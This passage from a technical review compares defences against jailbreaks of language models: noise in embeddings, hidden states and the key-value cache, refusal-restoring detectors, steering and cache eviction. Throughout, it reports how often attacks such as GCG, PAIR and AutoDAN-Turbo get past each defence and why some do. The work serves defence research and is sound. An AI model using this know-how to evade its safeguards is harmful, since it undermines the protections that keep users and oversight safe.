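| Vicuna-13B, RS | None | 96 | 61.5 | 47 |
| | SmoothLLM | 68 | 27.8 | 24 |
| | Character edits with token vote | 73 | 41.5 | about 29 |
| | RESTA, soft noise, σ = 1.5 | 44 | 59.2 | 34.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, RS | None | 69 | 51 | 38.3 |
| | SmoothLLM | 0 | not given | not given |
| | Character edits with token vote | 0 | 50.5 | 34.2 |
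| | RESTA, orthogonal noise, σ = 0.05 | 0 | 48.9 | 36.8 |

(The two SmoothLLM success rates for random search come from JailbreakBench, not from new measurements.)

On Vicuna, hard noise with σ = 1.0 stopped nearly all GCG attacks, but the IFEval score fell from 47 to 27.5. AlpacaEval fell less, from 61.5 to 50.3. Reducing σ to 0.8 restored most of the AlpacaEval score but little of the IFEval score. With only 100 prompts, GCG's 7% success rate against SmoothLLM does not differ reliably from its 9% or 2% against RESTA. RESTA's advantage over SmoothLLM in this comparison is that it degrades ordinary answers less.

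The variant with edited characters helps to separate the effect of embedding noise from that of the vote. That variant and RESTA at σ = 0.8 both scored 31.4 on IFEval, but GCG succeeded on 44% of prompts with character edits and 9% with embedding noise. On Llama 2, both methods stopped random search completely, and swapping 2% of the characters was enough to do so.

The success against GCG matters less because a simpler defence also stops GCG. Hase and colleagues found that a perplexity filter caught all GCG prompts and rejected fewer than 1% of harmless ones, but was nearly useless against PAIR and random search. A defender might therefore want noise against those two attacks, but they still succeeded 30% to 50% of the time against Vicuna with RESTA.

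The table also reports results from different types of noise for different attacks. Hard noise gave the best balance against PAIR and soft noise against random search on Vicuna, while the Llama 2 result comes from orthogonal noise. A deployed system would have to use one setting for all prompts, whatever the attack, so its results would probably be somewhat worse than those in the best rows.

The fall from 94% to 2% under a vote suggests that most points around a GCG prompt in embedding space do not lead to compliance, as the pocket hypothesis predicts. It does not show that they lead to refusals, because the judge could label an answer only safe or unsafe and would probably have counted a garbled or irrelevant answer as safe.

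### Searching for a noise that restores a refusal

Lin and colleagues' detector rejects a prompt if any disturbance leads to a refusal. It passes all other prompts to the model unchanged, so it affects the answer to a harmless prompt only if it wrongly rejects that prompt.

A single fixed strength would not work, because refusals and unaffected answers alternated in their scan, so a slightly stronger noise could undo a refusal that a weaker one had restored. Gibberish became common above a strength of 20, on a scale from −30 to 30. (The paper calls this scale a squared length, which cannot be negative, so its numbers are hard to compare with RESTA's σ.)

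To speed up the search, Lin and colleagues examined about 1,000 disturbances that had worked and found the vocabulary token nearest to each disturbed embedding. In some cases this was still the original token, but otherwise it was nearly always one of a few "anchor tokens". For Llama 2 and Vicuna, which share a tokenizer, three tokens ("oH", "wohl" and "irement") accounted for 90% of these cases. For Qwen2.5, "aquarium" alone accounted for 59%.

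Lin and colleagues interpret this as evidence of sensitive directions in embedding space, but they collected only successful disturbances. Strong noise can move an embedding far from its original token, and a few tokens may be the nearest ones to most such points, whether or not the model refuses. Finding the nearest tokens for unsuccessful disturbances too would help rule out this explanation.

The detector first tests four points on the line from the original embedding to each anchor's embedding. If none leads to a refusal, it tries random strengths and narrows the range whenever the model produces gibberish. The detection rate rose steeply over the first 16 tries and reached 90% within 50. The random search needed fewer tries than a scan in small fixed steps. On Qwen2.5, it took 18.0 tries on average to reach its full detection rate, compared with 29.1 for the scan. The difference was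 smaller for reaching nine tenths of that rate, which took 4.6 and 5.6 tries respectively.

These averages understate how much computation the detector needs, because a search stops early only when it finds a refusal. A harmless prompt passes only after the search has used its whole budget. With a budget of 50 tries, every ordinary question would require 50 extra runs, although each can stop once it is clear whether the model refuses. Finding the anchors also took about 30 GPU hours, one for each of 30 prompts. A defender has to do this only once per model, and perhaps less often, since the anchors for Qwen2.5-7B gave a defence success rate of 87% on Qwen3-8B.

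The detector caught between 87% and 100% of the successful prompts from GCG, PAIR, random search and few-shot attacks (I-FSJ), but only 65% of those from AutoDAN-Turbo on Vicuna, 68% on Llama 2 and 52% on Qwen2.5. It wrongly flagged at most 2% of prompts from AlpacaEval and IFEval, which consist largely of ordinary instructions. A harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, may be much closer to being refused, and noise may more easily make the model refuse it.

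Lin and colleagues also compared the detector with separate models trained to recognise harmful text. GuardReasoner caught 65% to 76% of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts but wrongly flagged 38% of AlpacaEval prompts and 24% of IFEval prompts. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 0% of AlpacaEval and 4% of IFEval, but caught only 18% to 49% of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts.

The next table compares the detector with RESTA. Each cell gives the percentage without a defence, with RESTA and with the detector.

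| | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, GCG | 80 / 2 / 1 | 3 / 0 / 0 | 19 / 8 / 0 |
| ASR, PAIR | 69 / 30 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 31 / 22 / 4 |
| ASR, RS | 89 / 44 / 11 | 90 / 0 / 0 | 85 / 50 / 2 |
| ASR, few-shot (I-FSJ) | 95 / 35 / 0 | 98 / 15 / 0 | 91 / 38 / 1 |
| ASR, AutoDAN-Turbo | 75 / 44 / 26 | 31 / 20 / 10 | 60 / 49 / 29 |
| AlpacaEval | 61.5 / 50.3 / 61.2 | 53.2 / 48.9 / 52.5 | 68.7 / 59.6 / 68.7 |
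| IFEval | 47.0 / 27.5 / 47.0 | 38.3 / 36.8 / 37.5 | 61.6 / 57.0 / 61.6 |

The detector does better in nearly every row, but the comparison for Vicuna is not entirely fair to RESTA. The RESTA figures for GCG, PAIR and random search match those of Hase and colleagues almost exactly, although the two papers report different success rates without a defence (80% and 94% for GCG). Lin and colleagues may therefore have copied the figures instead of running RESTA on their own prompts. The column also combines two settings. The 44% for random search matches soft noise, which scored 59.2 on AlpacaEval, but the AlpacaEval score shown here, 50.3, matches hard noise with σ = 1.0.

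The results for Qwen2.5, which Hase and colleagues did not test, avoid this problem and show a similar gap. Much of the gap probably comes from the different decision rules. The detector needs only one refusal among dozens of tries, whereas RESTA needs the refusing copies to win a vote among ten.

Lin and colleagues extended the method to models whose embeddings they could not access. They searched for effective disturbances to an open model's embeddings, converted the disturbed embeddings to nearby tokens and put the corresponding words into the prompt. The target models therefore received edited text rather than noisy embeddings. With one substitution per prompt, the method caught 33% of PAIR prompts on GPT-4.1 and 27% on Gemini 2.5. With many candidate substitutions, it caught 71% and 83% respectively.

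### Why noise in deeper layers does less

Lin and colleagues found that noise restored refusals less often when they added it in deeper layers. Even very strong noise in a middle layer seldom restored one. They show the results as coloured bars for different noise strengths and do not give a refusal rate for each layer, so the size of the difference is uncertain. They suggest that noise grows as later layers process it, so noise added in a late layer has fewer layers in which to grow.

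An experiment by Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, partly tests Lin and colleagues' explanation. They took plain harmful prompts that Vicuna-7B normally refuses and moved the last token's hidden state by a distance r in a random direction, at one layer at a time. As r grew, the model refused less often. The refusal rate fell most steeply between r = 10 and r = 20 in the first layer, and at larger distances in deeper layers. A random shift of a given size therefore has less effect in deeper layers, as the explanation predicts.

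But the same result would follow if hidden states became longer with depth. Each layer adds its output to the existing vector, so later hidden states are usually longer, and a shift of fixed size changes them proportionally less. Lin and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both used absolute strengths. Setting the noise to, for example, 10% of the hidden state's length at every layer would show whether depth itself matters.

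Neither explanation accounts for why strong noise also failed. If noise in a middle layer were merely too weak by the time it reached the output, stronger noise should have produced more refusals, yet they remained rare across the whole range of noise strengths. Steering shows that a change in a middle layer can produce refusals. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), adding a vector that represents harmfulness worked best at layer 9 in Llama 2 and at about layer 13 in Qwen2. Evidently, enough layers remain after those points to turn a suitable change into a refusal.

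The direction of the change is a more likely obstacle. Gao and colleagues compared the hidden states of 32,507 harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts in Vicuna-7B. They concluded that the harmful prompts the model refuses occupy a bounded region and that jailbreak prompts mostly lie outside it. If so, a random step from a jailbreak prompt's hidden state will rarely land inside the region, because in 4,096 dimensions vastly more directions miss it than lead into it. Taking a longer step doesn't improve the odds. Random steps from inside the region will tend to leave it, which fits the loss of refusals in Gao and colleagues' own test.

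A bounded region of refusal is the reverse of the pocket hypothesis, in which small regions of compliance lie among refusals. Both could be true at different depths in the model. RESTA's results against GCG fit pockets in embedding space, while the results for hidden states fit a bounded region of refusal. Gao and colleagues' map is only a rough guide because they inferred the region from one model, partly by projecting thousands of dimensions onto two.

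### Randomness or direction

When researchers replay a fixed set of attack prompts, fewer succeed because the noise displaces the embeddings, not because the noise is random. If the defender drew RESTA's ten noise patterns once, stored them and used them for every prompt, the expected attack success rate would be the same, because the prompts were written without knowledge of the noise. Drawing new noise for each prompt helps only against an attacker who would otherwise learn the stored patterns and work around them.

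Steering moves a hidden state towards refusal much more efficiently than random noise does. In the notation of *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), steering replaces the hidden state x with x + c·r, where r is the refusal direction and c sets the strength, so the whole change lies along r. Random noise in a state with 4,096 numbers has only about 1/64 of its length along r, and it points towards refusal only half of the time.

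In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), steering models by adding refusal directions to their hidden states raised refusal rates strongly in Llama models, moderately in Qwen and less in Gemma. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stronger steering raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together until both approached saturation, and that this held for several different refusal directions. A defence that applies a fixed push towards refusal therefore needs a way to select which prompts to steer.

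Gao and colleagues tried to solve this with a correction that depends on the hidden state. Their Activation Boundary Defense replaces each number x in selected layers by

x′ = α tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

where μ is an average measured on harmful prompts, and α and β are tuned for each layer. When αβ is close to 1, numbers near μ hardly change, while outliers move back to within α of μ. An automatic search chose mainly early and middle layers, such as layers 5 and 12 of the 32 in Vicuna-7B. Converted to attack success rates, the results on 50 harmful requests were:

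| | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 96 → 0 | 50 → 0 |
| AutoDAN | 94 → 56 | 2 → 0 |
| PAIR | 70 → 24 | 28 → 8 |
| DeepInception | 90 → 42 | 26 → 0 |

AutoDAN is an earlier attack than AutoDAN-Turbo, and DeepInception wraps the request in a nested story. Gao and colleagues report an average defence success rate above 98%, which is close to the Llama 2 column but well above the roughly 70% in the Vicuna column. Vicuna's ordinary answers did not get worse, scoring an average of 3.33 out of 5 with the defence and 3.28 without it, and each query took less than 1% longer. The method disturbs hidden states without randomness, and no random-noise defence has yet worked at that depth with so little effect on ordinary use.

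A defender can also read the hidden states without changing them. As the model writes each token, Liu and colleagues' TrajGuard measures whether its hidden states are closer to those typical of harmless or of harmful instructions. If the average over recent tokens stays on the harmful side for three steps in a row, TrajGuard pauses generation and has the model itself classify the text so far as safe or unsafe. Across 12 attacks and four open models, TrajGuard stopped 95% of attacks on average, with a false-alarm rate below 1.5%, and added 5.2 milliseconds per token. Harmless answers are unchanged unless the safety check wrongly stops them.

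Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, change hidden states during decoding with neither noise nor a precomputed refusal direction. TERM monitors how widely attention spreads over earlier tokens at one layer. It compares this spread with its level during prefill and turns a lasting increase into a control value C between 0 and 1. The layer normally adds an update R to the hidden state h. TERM changes the result to

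h + ωR, with ω = 1 − βC and never below −1

so that a small C leaves the update nearly intact, a larger C shrinks it and a still larger C reverses it. Dang and colleagues tested TERM on seven attacks and on two sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous, XSTest and OKTest. The table gives their averages, converted to attack success rates, beside those for AdaSteer, the strongest of the steering methods they tried.

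| | No defence | AdaSteer | TERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASR | 61.9 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless refused | 5.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASR | 58.6 | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmless refused | 5.0 | 8.9 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ASR | 69.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, harmless refused | 13.7 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

TERM kept 94.3% of the undefended model's writing speed on Llama 3.1. It defended some other models less well. On Qwen3-8B, for example, the average attack success rate fell only from 33.3% to 31.6%. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

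When TERM could shrink the update but not reverse it, the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 was 58.3%, hardly better than with no defence. This ablation shows that the larger change allowed by reversal was needed, but it doesn't show that the direction of the change was needed. Relative to the normal output h + R, TERM changes the hidden state by (ω − 1)R, which points against R whether the update is shrunk or reversed. Removing the update entirely changes the hidden state by −R, and reversing it fully changes it by −2R.

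TERM moved the average hidden state towards the refusal direction on GCG prompts and away from it on the harmless XSTest prompts. Random noise with mean zero would, on average, move it neither way at the layer where the noise is added. The experiments lack a control that adds a random vector of the same length as TERM's change, at the same layer and the same moments. If that restored refusals nearly as often, the timing and size of the disturbance would matter more than its direction.

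## Noising, masking and reordering the key-value cache

Noise in the key-value cache changes only the information that later tokens get from earlier ones, not the prompt's own hidden states. Even without a direct test against jailbreak prompts, a defender can learn a good deal from the attention formula and from experiments in which researchers damaged caches for other reasons.

Each layer runs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and every head has its own queries, keys and values, each 128 numbers long. A head's output is Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the weight the head gives to token i and vᵢ is that token's value.

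### Noise on values and keys

Suppose the defender replaces every value vᵢ with vᵢ + σεᵢ, where each εᵢ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The weights depend only on the query and the keys, so they stay the same, and the output becomes

Σ aᵢvᵢ + σ Σ aᵢεᵢ

The added term has mean zero and variance σ² Σ aᵢ² in each dimension, so the noise in the output is smaller when attention is spread widely than when it is concentrated on one token. If 100 entries share attention equally, every weight is 0.01, the squared weights add up to 0.01, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1σ. If one entry holds 90% of the attention, the squared weights add up to a little over 0.81 and the standard deviation is about 0.9σ.

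Value noise should then harm answers that copy a name or number from the prompt more than answers that depend on the prompt's overall meaning. By the same reasoning, a role-play jailbreak whose effect is spread over hundreds of tokens might withstand the noise better than an attack that relies on a few heavily attended ones. Nobody seems to have checked this.

Noise on keys changes the weights themselves. The score of token i is q·kᵢ/√d, and replacing kᵢ with kᵢ + σεᵢ shifts it by a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation

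τ = σ|q|/√d

where |q| is the length of the query. The softmax takes the exponential of each score, so a shift in the score multiplies the entry's weight (before the weights are rescaled to add up to one) by exp(τzᵢ), with zᵢ a standard normal number. At τ = 0.1, 95% of these factors lie between 0.82 and 1.22. At τ = 1 they lie between 0.14 and 7.1, and at τ = 2 between 0.02 and 50. The same σ can be harmless in one head and ruinous in another where queries are longer.

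With τ = 1, attention shared equally by 100 entries becomes about as concentrated as if only 40 shared it. If one entry held 90% and many weak entries shared the rest, its share typically falls to about 85%, and in about 2% of draws it falls below 42%. The typical share drops because exp(τz) has a median of 1 but a mean of exp(τ²/2), or 1.65 at τ = 1. Before normalisation, the combined weight of the many weak entries therefore grows by about 65%, while the strong entry's median weight stays the same.

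Unlike value noise, key noise therefore changes a head's average output. In the earlier model of the margin between complying and refusing, key noise could then produce a nonzero mu even if every later layer were linear. It is unknown whether this would push the model towards refusal or compliance.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, studied attacks that corrupt a model's keys and derived an upper bound on the damage. If the change to a key has length at most L, its attention score for a query q of d numbers changes by at most |q|L/√d. Random noise rarely comes near this limit, because a change reaches it only if it is parallel to the query. A noise vector of 128 numbers, each with standard deviation σ, has a length of about 11σ but typically extends only about σ along the query, so the limit is about 11 times the typical shift. This is consistent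 with their finding that measured changes stayed well below the bound. They present it as a bound on the next-token logits, but they derive it only for the attention scores of one layer, omitting the values and later layers that turn those scores into logits.

### Why shuffling the cache does nothing

The sum Σ aᵢvᵢ does not depend on the order of its terms, so the software can move keys and values around in memory without changing it, as long as each key stays with its value. Llama, Qwen and most other recent open models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each key by an angle that depends on the token's position. If the software stores the keys after this rotation, each stored key already encodes that position. Randomly shuffling the key-value pairs then adds no randomness to the answer, because each query's scores and weights stay the same and so does the output, apart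 from rounding.

KV-Cloak, a privacy scheme, makes deliberate use of this fact. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, showed that someone who can read a server's cache can reconstruct the user's prompt from it, and they designed KV-Cloak to prevent this. For a block K of keys, typically 16 tokens, it stores

K′ = SP(K + A)M

where S and M are secret invertible matrices, A is a secret mask and P is a random reordering that changes with every block. Values get the same treatment. Before attention uses the block, the software undoes everything except the reordering, which it can leave in place because it makes no difference. On six models, scores on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) did not change, and scores on SQuAD (questions about a given passage) moved by at most 0.6 points. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, have since recovered users'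 tokens from caches protected by KV-Cloak, and its developers confirmed the weakness, so its claim to protect privacy is in doubt. It was never a defence against jailbreaks. A model that gives the same answers with KV-Cloak as without it will also answer the same jailbreak prompts.

For reordering to disturb the model, a defender would have to separate keys from their values or give tokens new positions. Separating keys from values applies the attention weight meant for one token to another token's value. This changes nothing if all entries receive equal attention, because the output is then a plain average of the values. If one entry receives 90% of the attention, the output becomes mostly the value of an unrelated token. A defender can weaken the effect only by mismatching fewer pairs, because the degree of mismatch within a pair cannot be adjusted like the amount of noise added to a value.

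Assigning new positions to cached keys gives finer control. For example, the software can rotate a key as if its token were two places later, which changes its apparent distance from every later token. This differs from rearranging the words of the prompt, because the model computed the keys and values with the words in their original order, and those above the first layer already reflect that context. Reordering the cache would also assign new positions in a system that stores unrotated keys and rotates them according to their place in memory.

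### Random masking

Masking hides some entries and lets the remaining weights add up to one again:

output = Σ aᵢvᵢ / Σ aᵢ, with both sums over the entries that remain

*A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction* (Geh, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as an expected value, with the weights as probabilities and the output as the average of the values. Masking restricts this average to the surviving tokens. The resulting error enters the queries, keys and values of every later layer, and through them affects every later token.

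Suppose masking removes each cache entry with a 10% probability. If 100 entries share attention equally, the output moves by only about 3% of the spread among their values. If one entry holds 90% of the attention, the output hardly changes in the nine draws out of ten that keep it, but in the tenth the output becomes an average of entries that had mattered very little. Masking therefore concentrates its damage in a few draws instead of spreading it over all of them as noise does. Average accuracy over many prompts can look fine even if the model occasionally loses the one word an answer depended on.

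How often a crucial token disappears completely depends on whether all heads use the same mask. If the software hides the same 1% of tokens from every head, this happens in one answer out of a hundred. If it draws a separate 1% mask for each head, the token goes missing in about 10 of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 heads but almost never in all of them.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Random Attention*, provide some evidence that these spare copies help. They planted facts in the cache and varied how many heads kept them. The model almost never retrieved a fact kept in only one head, but almost always retrieved one kept in several. Their main experiments concern eviction, which permanently deletes entries to save memory. As a model wrote out long solutions, they deleted entries at random, separately in each head.

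On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B scored 93.9% with its full cache. With about a quarter of the usual cache entries, it scored 45.9% when random eviction could delete the prompt and 87.4% when it could not. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the model restating its intermediate results as it reasons, while the question appears only once.

This is a problem for a defender because a jailbreak is also part of the prompt. Masking only entries outside the prompt has little effect on accuracy but leaves the attack intact, and masking the prompt itself can remove parts of a harmless question. However, a defender would not need to discard three quarters of the cache, so the loss of accuracy could be much smaller than in these experiments. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that replacing a fixed ranking with sampling can improve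 even an eviction scheme that already ranks entries by importance.

Many masking schemes drop some entries more often than others, which distorts the attention weights. Suppose the system prompt holds half of the attention and is never masked, while each of the other entries survives with probability 0.5. On average, the other entries that survive hold a quarter of the original attention, so after rescaling the system prompt's share rises from 50% to about 67%. Adding log(1/πᵢ) to the score of each surviving entry, where πᵢ is its probability of surviving, can correct this. At πᵢ = 0.5, the correction doubles the entry's weight before rescaling, to make up for a similar entry that was dropped. Without it, the scheme strengthens the system prompt as well as adding randomness, and either could explain a fall in attack success.

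### Estimating the error of a random mask

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design*, use these known probabilities to estimate how far eviction has moved the output of attention. Their method always keeps the first four tokens, the 32 most recent ones and those with the highest importance scores. It keeps each of the others at random, with a probability that rises with its score, and applies the log(1/πᵢ) correction. The variance of the resulting error is then approximately

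(1/N²) Σ (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ² × wᵢ² |vᵢ − y|²

where the sum runs over the surviving entries that could have been dropped, wᵢ is the exponential of the entry's original score, y is the corrected output and N is the sum of wᵢ/πᵢ over all survivors. An entry adds a lot to the estimate if it had a small chance of surviving, a large weight and a value far from the output. The survivors can represent the lost entries because chance alone decided which of them remained.

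A fixed rule that keeps the top-scoring entries allows no such estimate. Xie and Alanwar showed this by shuffling the values of the entries the rule had deleted. The true error ranged from 0.014 to 0.898, although the remaining cache was identical each time.

In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a variance-based upper limit on the error held in 96.9% to 97.7% of 12,096 cases. The limit was loose, with a median about three times the median error when a quarter of the cache remained. At that size, the median error was 3.2% of the output for the paper's method, 4.5% for keeping the top-scoring entries and 23.9% for uniform random sampling. A defender who masks the same share of entries without regard to their importance should expect an error closer to 23.9%.

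In the paper, one assistant sampled cache entries at random and went back to the deleted material whenever the estimated error was too high. With a tenth of the cache left, it answered 97% of questions about earlier parts of a thirty-turn conversation, compared with 9% for an assistant that kept the top-scoring entries, but it went back to the deleted material for nearly every question. Without this step, random sampling answered only 11% to 19% of the questions across cache sizes from 10% to 30%.

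The estimate has a narrower use in a jailbreak defence. A defender who hides cache entries only temporarily still has them and could compute the exact error by running a full attention step. A small attention error also does not guarantee a good answer. On a set of long-document tasks, the estimate predicted wrong answers only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.555 to 0.572).

### Noise written once and noise redrawn

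The software can add noise to the cache once, after prefill, or leave the cache clean and draw new noise each time a token reads it. Noise added once stays for the whole answer. If later tokens attend to the prompt in much the same way, it shifts their outputs in the same direction, and averaging over 100 tokens does not reduce the shift. With new noise at each read, the average shift over 100 tokens is a tenth as large.

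If a mask has a 1% chance of hiding a crucial token, a mask fixed for the whole answer hides that token throughout 1% of answers and spoils them. A mask redrawn at every step hides it at least once in 63% of 100-token answers, usually for only one step. Even one step can do lasting damage, because the token the model writes at that step becomes part of the text, and its keys and values enter the cache.

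The cache of Llama-2-7B holds 262,144 numbers per token, so redrawing the noise for a 1,000-token prompt takes 262 million random numbers for each new token. The formulas above allow a shortcut, because fresh value noise has the same effect as adding normal noise with standard deviation σ√(Σ aᵢ²) to the output of each head, and fresh key noise has the same effect as adding noise with standard deviation τ to each score. Value noise redrawn at every read is therefore a kind of hidden-state noise, scaled by how concentrated attention is. It is closely related to the noise that rarely restored refusals in Lin and colleagues' tests.

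A third possibility, which can easily happen by mistake, is that noise accumulates. Hossain and colleagues' procedure adds noise to a stored key and writes the result back, so the key becomes noisier each time it is selected. After 100 additions, the noise has a standard deviation of 10σ. They found continuous corruption more harmful than intermittent corruption, as accumulation would produce. A defender who wants a constant noise strength has to add noise to the clean key each time.

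Noise added to the cache after prefill does not affect the first token of the answer. A defender may therefore prefer to run prefill on all but the last token of the prompt, perturb the cache and then process the last token, so that the first token of the answer also depends on the perturbed entries.

### Prefixes shared between requests

Systems that serve many users routinely store blocks of the cache and share them between requests, as Yi and colleagues describe. If thousands of requests begin with the same system prompt, the software can compute that prompt's keys and values once and reuse them.

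Noise written into a shared block reaches every request that uses it, so an attacker can learn to work around it. Voting over several copies also becomes less effective, since all the copies contain the same random noise. Giving each request its own noisy version avoids both problems but loses the memory saved by sharing. At two bytes per number, a 1,000-token prefix takes about 0.5 gigabytes in Llama-2-7B, so 20 simultaneous requests with separate versions would need about 10 gigabytes instead of 0.5.

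The simplest solution is to leave the system prompt clean and perturb only the user's message, as RESTA does with embeddings. The software must then keep the noisy blocks out of the shared store, or the next turn of the conversation, or another request with the same opening, could reuse a noisy block and add noise to it again. It must also keep out the blocks of later tokens, even if they received no noise directly, because the model computed their keys and values from noisy reads. Drawing fresh noise at each read, without storing it, avoids most of these problems for the stored prefix, which stays clean and shareable.

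### Damage to ordinary answers

Luo and colleagues tested random noise as an alternative to KV-Cloak, and their results are the most direct measurement of the effect of noise written into a cache. They ran prefill, added Gaussian noise to the keys and values, and had the model answer from the noisy cache. The table shows scores in per cent without and with noise.

| | MMLU | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
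| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5 → 26.2 | 45.7 → 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.9 → 37.9 | 65.2 → 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 → 28.3 | 70.8 → 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.0 → 4.2 | 63.0 → 0.0 |

The larger models nearly stopped answering SQuAD questions correctly, while some kept part of their MMLU score. This fits the calculation for value noise, since a SQuAD answer has to repeat particular words from a passage and probably depends on focused attention. However, the comparison makes MMLU performance look better preserved than it was, because guessing among four options scores 25%.

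Luo and colleagues set the noise through a privacy budget, a number that falls as the noise gets stronger. They do not report σ relative to the size of the keys and values, so a defender cannot copy the setting directly. Performance fell sharply as the budget shrank. With a budget ten times larger than in the table, Llama-3.2-1B scored 29.9% on MMLU and 44.3% on SQuAD, close to its scores without noise. With a budget ten times smaller than in the table, it scored 5.2% and 0%. Luo and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the many cached numbers close to zero, which even modest noise can swamp.

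Hossain and colleagues also report large drops in performance, but with noise of σ = 5.0, which is 25 times the largest value in the main range they list (0.01 to 0.2). At that level, accuracy on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, fell from 91.0% to 69.5%, and the F1 score on SQuAD fell from 77.4 to 7.2. Milder corruption often had no visible effect. Llama-2-7B scored 60.0% on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, with or without any of three protective measures against the corruption. One of those measures was random masking of cached entries, so this test shows neither benefit nor harm from masking.

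Their other results are hard to apply to chat models. Most comparisons of layers and noise strengths used DistilBERT, a small model that reads a whole text at once and does not generate an answer from a cache. Corruption in its first and third layers lowered accuracy considerably, but the same comparison for GPT-2 Medium, which generates text, found almost no change. They also tested setting keys to zero, which is not the same as masking them. A zero key gives its token a score of zero, so if the original score was −3, the token's weight before rescaling grows twentyfold.

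*KV Cache is More Robust Than You Think in Large Language Models*, an informal test published on a personal website, replaced randomly chosen cache entries in Qwen2.5-7B with Gaussian noise, zeros or entries from unrelated text. The table gives the model's accuracy, in per cent, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Share of entries replaced | Gaussian noise | Zeros | Unrelated text |
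|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| 2% | 2 | 75 | 86 |
| 10% | 2 | 62 | 81 |
| 30% | 2 | 5 | 50 |

This is weak evidence. Each figure rests on only 100 questions, and the write-up omits the size of the noise. The gap between 2% and 75% is far too large to be chance, but it may depend on how large the noise was. If the noise gave random keys scores with a standard deviation of 5, the highest of 20 such scores would typically be about 9, and that entry would get some 11,000 times the weight of an entry with a score of zero. A few random entries could then receive nearly all of the attention and fill the output with noise. Small noise added to existing keys would not have this effect. Entries from unrelated text have keys and values of normal size, which may be why they did so little harm.

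The same test replaced 2% of the entries with Gaussian noise in one group of layers at a time. Accuracy was 64% for layers 0 to 6, 51% for layers 7 to 13, 86% for layers 14 to 20 and 12% for layers 21 to 27. A defender would lose the least accuracy by adding noise to layers 14 to 20, but noise that barely affects the answer to a mathematics problem may also barely affect the answer to a jailbreak prompt.

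## What altered caches do to jailbreaks and refusals

There is no direct test of a randomly perturbed cache as a jailbreak defence, so the nearest evidence comes from cache compression. Most compression methods are deterministic, so the same prompt always produces the same altered cache. Eviction removes entries from the cache, which resembles masking. Quantization stores each number with fewer bits, which resembles noise because it adds a rounding error to every entry.

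### Eviction and merging under attack

Deleting cache entries can make a model easier to attack. In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) attacked Llama-3.1-8B with AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write readable jailbreak prompts. They tested the model without compression and with FastKV, which processes every token up to a chosen layer and then passes on only those with the highest attention scores, here a quarter of them. Averaged over ten random seeds, FastKV raised the attack success rate from 44.0% to 50.6% when Llama itself wrote the prompts, and from 29.9% to 63.2% when Mistral-NeMo wrote them.

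Ni and Lao suggest that the disguise in a jailbreak prompt attracts most of the attention, so FastKV drops words from the harmful request. The later layers then lack the evidence that would have triggered a refusal.

SnapKV, however, barely changed the success of GCG and AutoDAN in earlier work that Ni and Lao cite. It keeps the cache entries that the most recent tokens attend to. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader study, *When Efficiency Meets Safety* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which examines how susceptible models are to jailbreaks under different compression methods and proposes a method called Safe-CAM.

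Cache Merging (CaM) is one of the few compression methods that involve chance. According to *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026), CaM removes a token's entry and uses a random draw to determine whether to divide its value equally among m neighbours that stay in the cache. A token with at least the average attention of its neighbours is always merged, and one with half that average has a 50% chance.

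Each neighbour j then carries an extra vᵢ/m, which adds vᵢ times the neighbours' average attention weight to the output. A token that received little attention can therefore contribute more to the output after merging than before. This might matter for jailbreaks, but CaM's randomness applies only to tokens of below-average importance, so even a test of CaM against jailbreaks would provide little evidence about a cache with noise in every entry.

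### Choosing which entries to delete

RobustKV, which Jiang, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, deletes cache entries specifically to stop jailbreaks. According to Ni and Lao, it relies on the observation that a jailbreak works only if its disguise draws attention away from the harmful request, so the words of the request tend to rank among the lowest in attention. RobustKV therefore deletes the lowest-ranked entries, typically 20%, in every attention head. This leaves mostly the disguise, so the model can no longer read the harmful request and answer it.

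Random deletion does not target particular tokens. Suppose ten tokens carry the harmful request and the defender deletes 20% of the prompt's tokens at random. This removes two of the ten on average, and the chance of removing all ten is about one in ten million. To remove all ten half of the time, the defender would have to delete 93% of the prompt, a rate that would also delete most of any harmless question. RobustKV could remove all ten by deleting 20% of the tokens if those ten did rank lowest.

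An attacker who knows about RobustKV can try to write prompts in which the harmful words attract more attention, but those words are then more likely to trigger a refusal. The RobustKV paper calls this trade-off an evasiveness dilemma. Ni and Lao object that the pattern is only an empirical regularity and may fail for role-play prompts, which can draw attention to the request.

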